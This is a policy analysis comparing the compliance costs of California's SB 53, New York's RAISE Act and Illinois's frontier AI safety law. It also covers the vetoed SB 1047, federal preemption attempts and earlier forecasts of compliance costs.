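The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use contracts or policies to stop them from doing so. It must inform them of their rights through notices in the workplace or in writing once a year.

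Large frontier developers also need an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. Many large companies already run a hotline that they could adapt. The remaining work, which is mostly legal, is to review employment and severance agreements, work out who counts as a covered employee and train managers.

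These rules create legal risk beyond their administrative cost. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that protected activity contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Employees can also sue smaller frontier developers, which are not subject to the civil penalties.

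SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban isn't confined to official filings, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. A cautious company will therefore have lawyers check what its executives and researchers plan to say about safety, which is a small but continuing cost.

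### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the whole article that the original act had created, so summaries written before the amendments describe rules that never applied to anyone.

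The frameworks that New York and California require cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster considers both the frameworks and the transparency reports identical in the two states. The wording differs slightly, however. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A framework so vague that it might not comply in California would be harder to defend in New York.

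The clearest difference between New York's law and California's is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Both define the term the same way, but New York gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer may have to report before it understands the cause. Fifteen days is long enough to investigate during office hours, but a 72-hour deadline requires people on call at weekends who can recognize a reportable event and have the authority to file. Developers that follow the EU Code already need such people to meet its two-day and five-day deadlines, and California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger creates a similar need, so the extra cost for these developers is probably small.

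New York also requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and offices, its major owners and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. A listed company must name only holders of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

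The filing goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 1 as the registration deadline. Developers therefore bear some of the cost of complying with RAISE in 2026, before the law applies.

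Large frontier developers must also pay for the office. The department divides its direct and indirect costs of running the law among them in "pro rata shares" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The statute gives neither an amount nor a formula for the shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally (both figures are invented), each would pay $1 million, or at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The bill may well start lower, since the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The entire charge is an incremental cost, because no developer would pay it without the law.

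The office's power to make rules creates a cost that is harder to predict. The office can require developers to report or publish more, for example by sending it their frameworks or giving it further information after an incident. California's legislature kept such decisions for itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. Spangler also reports that Hochul said New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not technical safeguards, so requiring them might need a new law.

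RAISE is lighter than SB 53 in one respect, since it has no whistleblower section. It has no audit requirement either.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty and the duty to publish a framework begin on January 1, 2028. A company that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty starts. The law sets no separate start date for release reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblower protections, so they take effect with the rest of the law, a year before the audit duty.

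The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The law doesn't require the auditor to test models, which is the job of an outside evaluator under the EU Code, so paying for one doesn't remove the need for the other.

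Auditors must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These conditions could leave developers with few firms to choose from in the first years, which would tend to raise fees.

The developer must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

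Keeping records for the auditor may cost more than the auditor's fee. The framework is binding, so the auditor has to check whether the company did what it promised, and the company needs records to show that it did. If a framework promises a security review every six months, the company has to document each review clearly enough for an outsider to follow. A longer, more specific framework takes more work to audit, which gives developers another reason to promise less. But the audit also supplies much of the checking that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing in California, and the attorney general could use a published report of deviations as evidence.

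Illinois's remaining additions are small. The deadline for reporting is 72 hours, as in New York, but the developer must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The risk summaries in a release report must be machine-readable. Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement much like New York's, but renew it every year. They also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The whistleblower duties closely follow California's, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates.

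### The three laws side by side

In the table, "all" means all frontier developers and "large" means large frontier developers. The California duties apply now. The New York and Illinois duties apply from January 1, 2027, unless the table gives a later date.

| Duty | Firms | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Same | Same, from January 1, 2028 |
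| Basic transparency report | All | By release | Same | Same |
| Risk summaries in that report | Large | By release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Large | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Critical safety incident report | All | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two bodies |
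| Report of imminent danger | All | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| No retaliation; notice of rights | All | Ongoing; posted notices or yearly written notice | None in this law | Same as California |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large | Monthly updates; quarterly reports to directors | None in this law | Same as California |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All | Ongoing | Same | Same |
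| No false statements about following the framework | Large | Ongoing | Same | Same |
| Disclosure statement | Large | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Share of the state's costs | Large | None | Yes; no amount in the statute | Yes; based on a yearly estimate |
| Outside audit | Large | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028; published within 30 days of receipt |

Most of the overlap adds very little to developers' costs. A large developer that releases four new frontier models in 2027 can satisfy all three states by publishing four transparency reports on its website. On the standard schedule, it would also send four quarterly summaries of internal risk to three offices, making 12 submissions of what could be the same four documents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports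 through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help the states more than the developers unless each state also agreed to accept a filing made in another.

Only four differences require separate work. Developers need a process that can produce an incident report within 72 hours, and they have to register and pay in both New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which is a minor technical task. From 2028, it also requires an audit, which is probably the most expensive of the four and the only one in which outsiders check a company's work.

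## Requirements dropped from the bills, and attempts to override state law

California's legislature voted to require yearly outside audits before Illinois's did. The requirement was part of SB 1047, which passed in August 2024 and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. SB 1047 and the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further than the laws the states eventually adopted. Both would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of large-scale harm, and SB 1047 would also have regulated training runs and cloud computing. Meanwhile, Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws altogether.

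### Which models SB 1047 covered

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would also have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds.

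SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a well-funded startup with no sales would have had the same duties as Google. Under SB 53, such a startup has only the lighter duties.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 later doubled the damage figure to $1 billion. SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which would have made it harder for a developer to know when its risk assessment was complete.

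### Duties before training

Most duties in the enacted laws concern a model's release or the developer's general procedures. SB 1047 would have required developers to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before training a model.

The security measures had to suit the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups that try to stay inside a network for a long time. This could have been expensive for a company with weak security, but some of the spending would have protected the developer's own investment, as with the EU's security rules.

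The protocol resembled today's safety frameworks but had to be more specific. Its requirements had to be clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It also had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown.

A developer that finished this work late would have had to postpone training. If it had rented 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one idle week would have cost about $34 million, though it could have used the chips for something else. Delay was mainly a risk for a company's first covered model, because the company could have reused most of the protocol for later ones.

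"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. It didn't cover other copies, so the duty did not prevent developers from publishing a model's weights. For a company running models in its own data centers, the cost of complying would have been mostly engineering and rehearsals. An actual shutdown would have cost far more in lost sales. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

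### Assessments, audits and the ban on unreasonable risk

A developer had to assess whether a covered model could cause or enable critical harm before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond those three purposes.

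These rules covered internal use as well as sales. A company that wanted its engineers to write product code with a new model would have had to complete the assessment first. SB 53 leaves this procedure to the developer.

From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Like the Illinois audit, the California audit would have required access to unredacted documents, a review of internal controls and a published report. But the California auditor would also have examined whether the developer met the duty of care and obeyed the ban on unreasonable risk, a much harder technical judgment than whether a company followed its own framework.

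The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have assessed the harm the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fall short. Preparing it would have taken staff and lawyers time, partly because a written admission that safeguards might fail could be used against the company.

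### Reasonable care and liability

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so they would not have been automatically liable for every catastrophe. A court could have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how thoroughly the developer investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison could have raised costs over time, because better practice at one company would have made weaker practice at a rival harder to defend.

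The attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and asked a court to order a change in conduct. The state could also have sought a civil penalty for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was limited to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $500 million in compute costs, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

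Developers could not have used contracts to pass this liability to customers. But they already faced much of the possible cost, because people harmed by a product can often sue for negligence under ordinary law. SB 1047 would have added a public enforcer, a standard written for AI, and the possibility of legal action before anyone was hurt.

The risk was greatest for companies that publish their model weights, because the assessment covered derivatives, including copies that others had modified, and a developer cannot recall published weights. Some companies might have kept their models closed as a result.

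### Customer checks by computing providers

SB 1047 also applied to companies that operate large computing clusters, whether or not they develop AI. A cluster counted if it was theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and had sufficiently fast networking. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips, each performing 312 trillion operations per second.

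When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- verify the customer's identity and record its means of payment;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses and times of its access to the system;
- be able to shut down the resources it was using.

Operators would have had to check repeat customers again each time and keep records of their own actions for seven years. Most of the cost would have been paperwork, plus some engineering for the shutdown capability. Cloud companies would have paid first and could have raised prices to recover the cost. Since few customers buy computing on this scale, even a careful check would have added little to the price of a $100 million training run.

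### The veto and the case for the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems, whether or not anyone used those systems in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

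In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom expressed concern about innovation but did not estimate costs. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His objection to size thresholds can't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since that law also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bigger change was that SB 53 dropped the ban, the duty of care and the audits.

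CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and warned that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation. In its statement, CalChamber also did not identify any requirement that would have done so.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "commonsense measure" that turned commitments large AI companies had already made into law, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If so, the added cost of testing and writing protocols would have been low for those companies. But making the commitments binding would still have exposed them to damages or state penalties, adding legal costs even if the safety work stayed the same.

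After the veto, Wiener objected that companies making decisions critical to public safety would remain without oversight, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. Newsom cited California's status as home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies when describing his responsibility to regulate the industry carefully. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's supporters Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cites the same figure as a reason to consider the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide.

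Newsom also asked AI experts to help develop "workable guardrails". The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy first outlined the approach that Ziosi calls "trust but verify", which became the basis of SB 53.

### RAISE as New York's legislature first passed it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was shorter than SB 1047, omitting its shutdown requirement, compliance audit and customer checks. Its duties began before deployment rather than before training. It applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It exempted universities doing academic research.

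Its definition of a frontier model included smaller models that had learned from a larger one, a technique called distillation, if the smaller model's own computing cost more than $5 million. This could have added assessments for the cheaper versions that large developers often release alongside a flagship model.

Before deployment, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. The bill's central prohibition was that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

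RAISE did not define "unreasonable". The developer would have first decided what counted as unreasonable, but the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A cautious company might have tested for longer or withheld a capability it would otherwise have sold. The ban would have changed less for a company that already followed the EU Code, because the Code has a similar ban but lets the developer set the risk levels.

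If a person misused a model, the act held the developer responsible only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. Individuals could not sue under the act.

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employee protections, which would have added some paperwork and legal exposure. The legislature dropped that section, and Hochul's amendments later removed the ban on unreasonable risk and replaced most of the remaining text with provisions modeled on California's law.

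The table compares the dropped duties with what the states adopted, and assigns each to the kinds of cost introduced at the beginning.

| Dropped duty | Bill | What the states adopted | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and security measures before training | SB 1047 | A framework with no deadline tied to training | Delay; testing and security |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 | None | Testing and security |
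| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Both | None | Withheld models; delay; legal exposure |
| Reasonable care or appropriate safeguards | Both | Safeguards that developers choose and describe | Testing and security; legal exposure |
| Test records that let others repeat the tests | Both | Summaries of assessments | Paperwork; testing and security |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047 | Illinois only, from 2028, with a narrower scope | Paperwork and staff |
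| Compliance statement signed by a senior officer | SB 1047 | None | Paperwork; legal exposure |
| Customer checks by computing providers | SB 1047 | None | Paperwork, mainly for cloud companies |
| Reports of theft or failed controls even if nobody is hurt | Both | Reports mostly limited to incidents that cause harm | Paperwork and staff |
| Penalties tied to compute cost, or up to $30 million | SB 1047 and RAISE respectively | At most $1 million per violation in California | Legal exposure |

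Apart from the audit requirement, which Illinois revived, the states mostly kept duties to describe and report. They dropped duties that would have let a court decide whether a developer had done enough. Estimates of what SB 1047 would have cost are therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, even though the two bills cover similar models and risks.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems. The bill would not have replaced those laws with federal safety duties. Senators later tried to tie the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

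No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time. New York's legislature had just passed RAISE, and California's was still considering SB 53. Developers had not yet spent much on complying with either, so the moratorium would have saved them nearly all of that cost.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband funds. The order also called for proposing to Congress a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

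The executive order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. Much of SB 53 could be challenged on that ground. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. A developer that stopped filing reports because of the order would still have been breaking California law, so the order added legal uncertainty without reducing compliance costs.

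It also failed to deter other states. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

### Attempts to override state law through Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the draft would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

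That wording would probably have covered state requirements for safety frameworks and risk assessments. Rules on whistleblowers and on reporting incidents after release would have been more open to dispute, since they also concern employment and the use of models. If the draft had become law that summer, the override would still have been in force when Illinois's audits start in 2028.

The draft also covered subjects unrelated to frontier safety. For example, it would have kept a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information in force through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

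In July, Obernolte and Trahan backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a part of the Great American AI Act turned into a separate bill. It would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Replacing state rules would have saved developers duplicate filings, but the audit requirement would have applied nationwide, possibly sooner than the one in Illinois.

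By mid-September, 11 AI bills in Congress had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

That same month, Senate negotiators considered a stricter proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Developers would no longer have had state reporting duties, but they would have had a federal duty of care, which California had dropped.

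In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to block than they were under existing law.

### The bills pending in December 2026

By early December the proposed terms had changed. Each of the three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

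Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally signed on to this version. The bill's main costs to developers would come from evaluations and reporting, although a government order blocking a model could cost them much more.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SB 1047 never required state approval before a release. Waiting for approval could become the largest burden on a developer if the review took longer than its other preparations for release.

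The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also require a company to limit how fast its AI capabilities grow or the resources it uses to develop them.

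Together, these provisions would raise all five kinds of cost. Limits on growth could be especially expensive because they might restrict a company's research as well as its sales. Emergency orders to stop a dangerous model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, also wanted Utah and other states to be free to adopt their own safeguards. Developers would therefore have to comply with federal rules as well as any stronger state ones. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

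| Federal measure | Duties for developers | Effect on state safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most could not be enforced for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Threat of lawsuits and lost funding; no repeal |
| House draft, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Three-year bar on laws targeting AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Frameworks, audits, model cards and incident reports | Uniform national standards intended to avoid differing state rules |
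| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; possible blocking of unsafe models | Override of state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations; possible blocking of dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations and approval before release | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testing, binding standards, liability and possible limits on growth | Stronger state laws remain |

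No federal measure had suspended any frontier safety duty by December 2026, though companies may have delayed some preparations in the hope of a federal override. New York's legislature and governor agreed to all the cuts made to the duties in RAISE.

### How costly is the patchwork?

Supporters of overriding state law argue that companies can't efficiently follow a different AI law in every state. This is reasonable in principle, because developers release the same model across the country and one state's unusual requirement can affect the product everywhere.

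The three frontier safety laws are a weak example of the problem of differing state requirements, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's SB 53 and few of their additions require separate work.

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $2 million a year on work that satisfies all three states, plus $200,000 per state on separate filings and fees, for a total of $2.6 million. One federal law with the same main duties and a single $200,000 filing would reduce this to $2.2 million, a saving of about 15 percent. A moratorium would save the full $2.6 million, but mostly by abolishing the duties rather than making them uniform.

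The original bills would have better supported the patchwork argument. SB 1047 required a protocol before training, while RAISE required one before deployment. They also defined large-scale harm differently, and only SB 1047 required audits and a shutdown capability. A developer could have combined the stricter parts of both into one company-wide policy, but it would still have faced two attorneys general applying different legal standards to the same release.

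Future rules could also make the enacted laws diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements, and regulators may disagree about how detailed a framework has to be. Another state could adopt something closer to SB 1047. These are reasons to expect a patchwork to become more expensive, not evidence that it was expensive in 2026, when California's was the only one of the three laws in force.

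State AI laws on other subjects create a separate burden. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, after a legislative session that addressed issues including deepfakes, privacy and job disruption. Complying with all these laws together may be expensive for a company, but the cost of a deepfake law is not evidence of what a frontier safety law costs.

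### When compliance with a federal standard counts

States can reduce duplication with federal rules without giving up their own laws. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the designated federal standard, and then follows it, also satisfies California's incident-reporting rules. If the developer breaks the federal standard, California can treat this as a violation of state law.

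Designating a federal reporting standard would save a developer from preparing two reports with different deadlines and contents, but it would not replace the safety framework, the transparency reports or the whistleblower protections. Each state decides which federal rules to accept, so California's approval would not apply in New York or Illinois. The clause will not reduce developers' work until there is a federal reporting standard to designate.

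The earlier bills made fewer allowances for federal rules. SB 1047's requirements applied except to the extent that federal law preempted them or they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The bill also required developers to consider federal guidance, but following it did not guarantee compliance. RAISE, as passed in June 2025, had no clause that let compliance with a federal standard count as compliance with the state law.

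## Cost estimates made before the laws applied

Between December 2023 and June 2025, forecasters estimated the cost of three sets of rules for frontier developers: a strict draft of the EU AI Act, a reporting rule from the US Commerce Department and an early version of New York's RAISE Act. None of these rules took effect in the form the forecasters assessed, so nobody can check the estimates against what companies later spent. The calculations still give a sense of how much paperwork and testing might cost and which other costs the forecasters didn't count.

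### The Future Society's forecast for the EU

In December 2023, EU negotiators were about to settle the AI Act, and one option was to leave general-purpose models largely to self-regulation. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, contributed its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) to that debate. The analysis forecast the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal and the most demanding text under negotiation. Article 28b would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (internal procedures for ensuring and recording compliance).

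The Future Society meant its forecast to capture incremental cost, so it priced only additional evaluation, documentation and quality management. It left out work that developers already did for other reasons, such as training models not to produce harmful speech. The total came to 1.34 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.42 percent at 10^25 and 0.07 percent at 10^26. The percentage falls because the investment grows about 33-fold over that range, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

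At 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that the US state laws later adopted, the forecast breaks down as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Forecast cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra staff for 5.33 months | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | 1.9 evaluations at about €216,000 each | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | Flat amount | €360,000 |
| Total | 0.07 percent of €1.99 billion | €1,414,000 |

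For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed a team of three operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year and two researchers at about €425,000, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job posting. The team would spend three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute would add a third to that time.

The Future Society assumed that an external evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would last three months. Outside experts would work 30 days at $3,000 a day, or about €83,000. The developer's own staff time supporting them would cost about €103,000, and the evaluator would charge a flat €30,000 for everything else. The Future Society also assumed a 90 percent chance that the model would fail its first evaluation and need a second, which gives the average of 1.9 evaluations per model.

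The documentation figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system's technical documentation and roughly €330,000 for a quality management system. The Future Society reasoned that a general-purpose model would be more complicated to document but that Article 28b required less, and it assumed that the two differences cancelled out.

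### Testing the assumptions

Five extra staff is plausible for a developer that already has a large testing team, but only two of the five would be researchers. Those two would supply about 220 working days over 5.33 months, compared with 400 in the earlier example based on the EU Code. The forecast is far too low for a company that had done little testing before, and it includes no computing costs for the tests.

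Even with 50 extra staff instead of five, internal evaluation would cost €6.4 million and the whole package €7.2 million, which is still only 0.36 percent of the investment.

The investment figure matters more, because €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion is for buying chips and other hardware, and the forecast charges all of it to a single model. The Future Society defended this by arguing that cloud companies often could not rent out large enough clusters, so developers had to buy their own. But a developer can use the same chips for its next model, or to serve customers. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, put the cost of a 10^26 training run in 2023 at roughly $100 million. The same €1.4 million (about $1.5 million) would be 1.5 percent of that, more than 20 times the published share. With 50 extra staff, the share would be nearly 8 percent.

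The rules also changed after the forecast. The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require a quality management system, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the forecast's 10^26 total. It does require incident reporting, which The Future Society did not price. Article 28b called for appropriate cybersecurity, but the forecast has no separate amount for it.

The Future Society concluded that compliance costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules. Its calculations support the weaker claim that the duties it priced would cost little, at least for companies that already tested their models. By contrast, the 17 percent overhead repeated in *Red Teaming AI Policy* would come to about €339 million for the same 10^26 model. Every list of staff and evaluators in the forecast comes to far less.

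### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The US government made its own forecast in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter if they were planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months or acquiring a computing cluster above a set size (Federal Register, 2024).

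BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, who owned the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer, and seven days to clarify one. The rule would have required companies to report test results but not to run any tests.

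BIS forecast that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. It believed between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Dividing the total by 15 gives about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 hours a quarter. BIS had some experience to draw on because it had sent companies a similar mandatory survey that January, but it published no dollar figure or breakdown by task.

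Three trade groups objected on October 11, 2024. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an association of computer and internet companies, called the figure a vast underestimate. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), from a software industry association, also said the work would take considerably more time, citing its members' experience. CCIA and SIIA both wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly.

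The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) gave the most specific reason. After surveying its members, it listed the teams that would need to contribute: those running the computing infrastructure, building models, testing them and forecasting customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers supporting each team. BIS's total of 5,000 hours implied an average of at least 333 hours per company, but the Chamber described 333 as the most BIS expected any company to spend. If only five companies had been covered, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

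None of the three groups gave its own estimate, and all of them represented companies that would have had to do the work. But the Chamber's list makes the objection plausible. If five teams each spent 40 hours on every quarterly report, the total would be 800 hours a year, which is more than twice the official average but less than half of one full-time job.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order two months later.

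### Estimates from language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used chatbots to estimate compliance time in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked each how many hours complying with a rule would take. For the first year of the BIS rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

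Rinehart turned to language models because official estimates of paperwork are often poor. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It found that 76 of the 200 estimates it examined, like the later BIS forecast, did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, the review gives no reason to assume that an official figure is too low.

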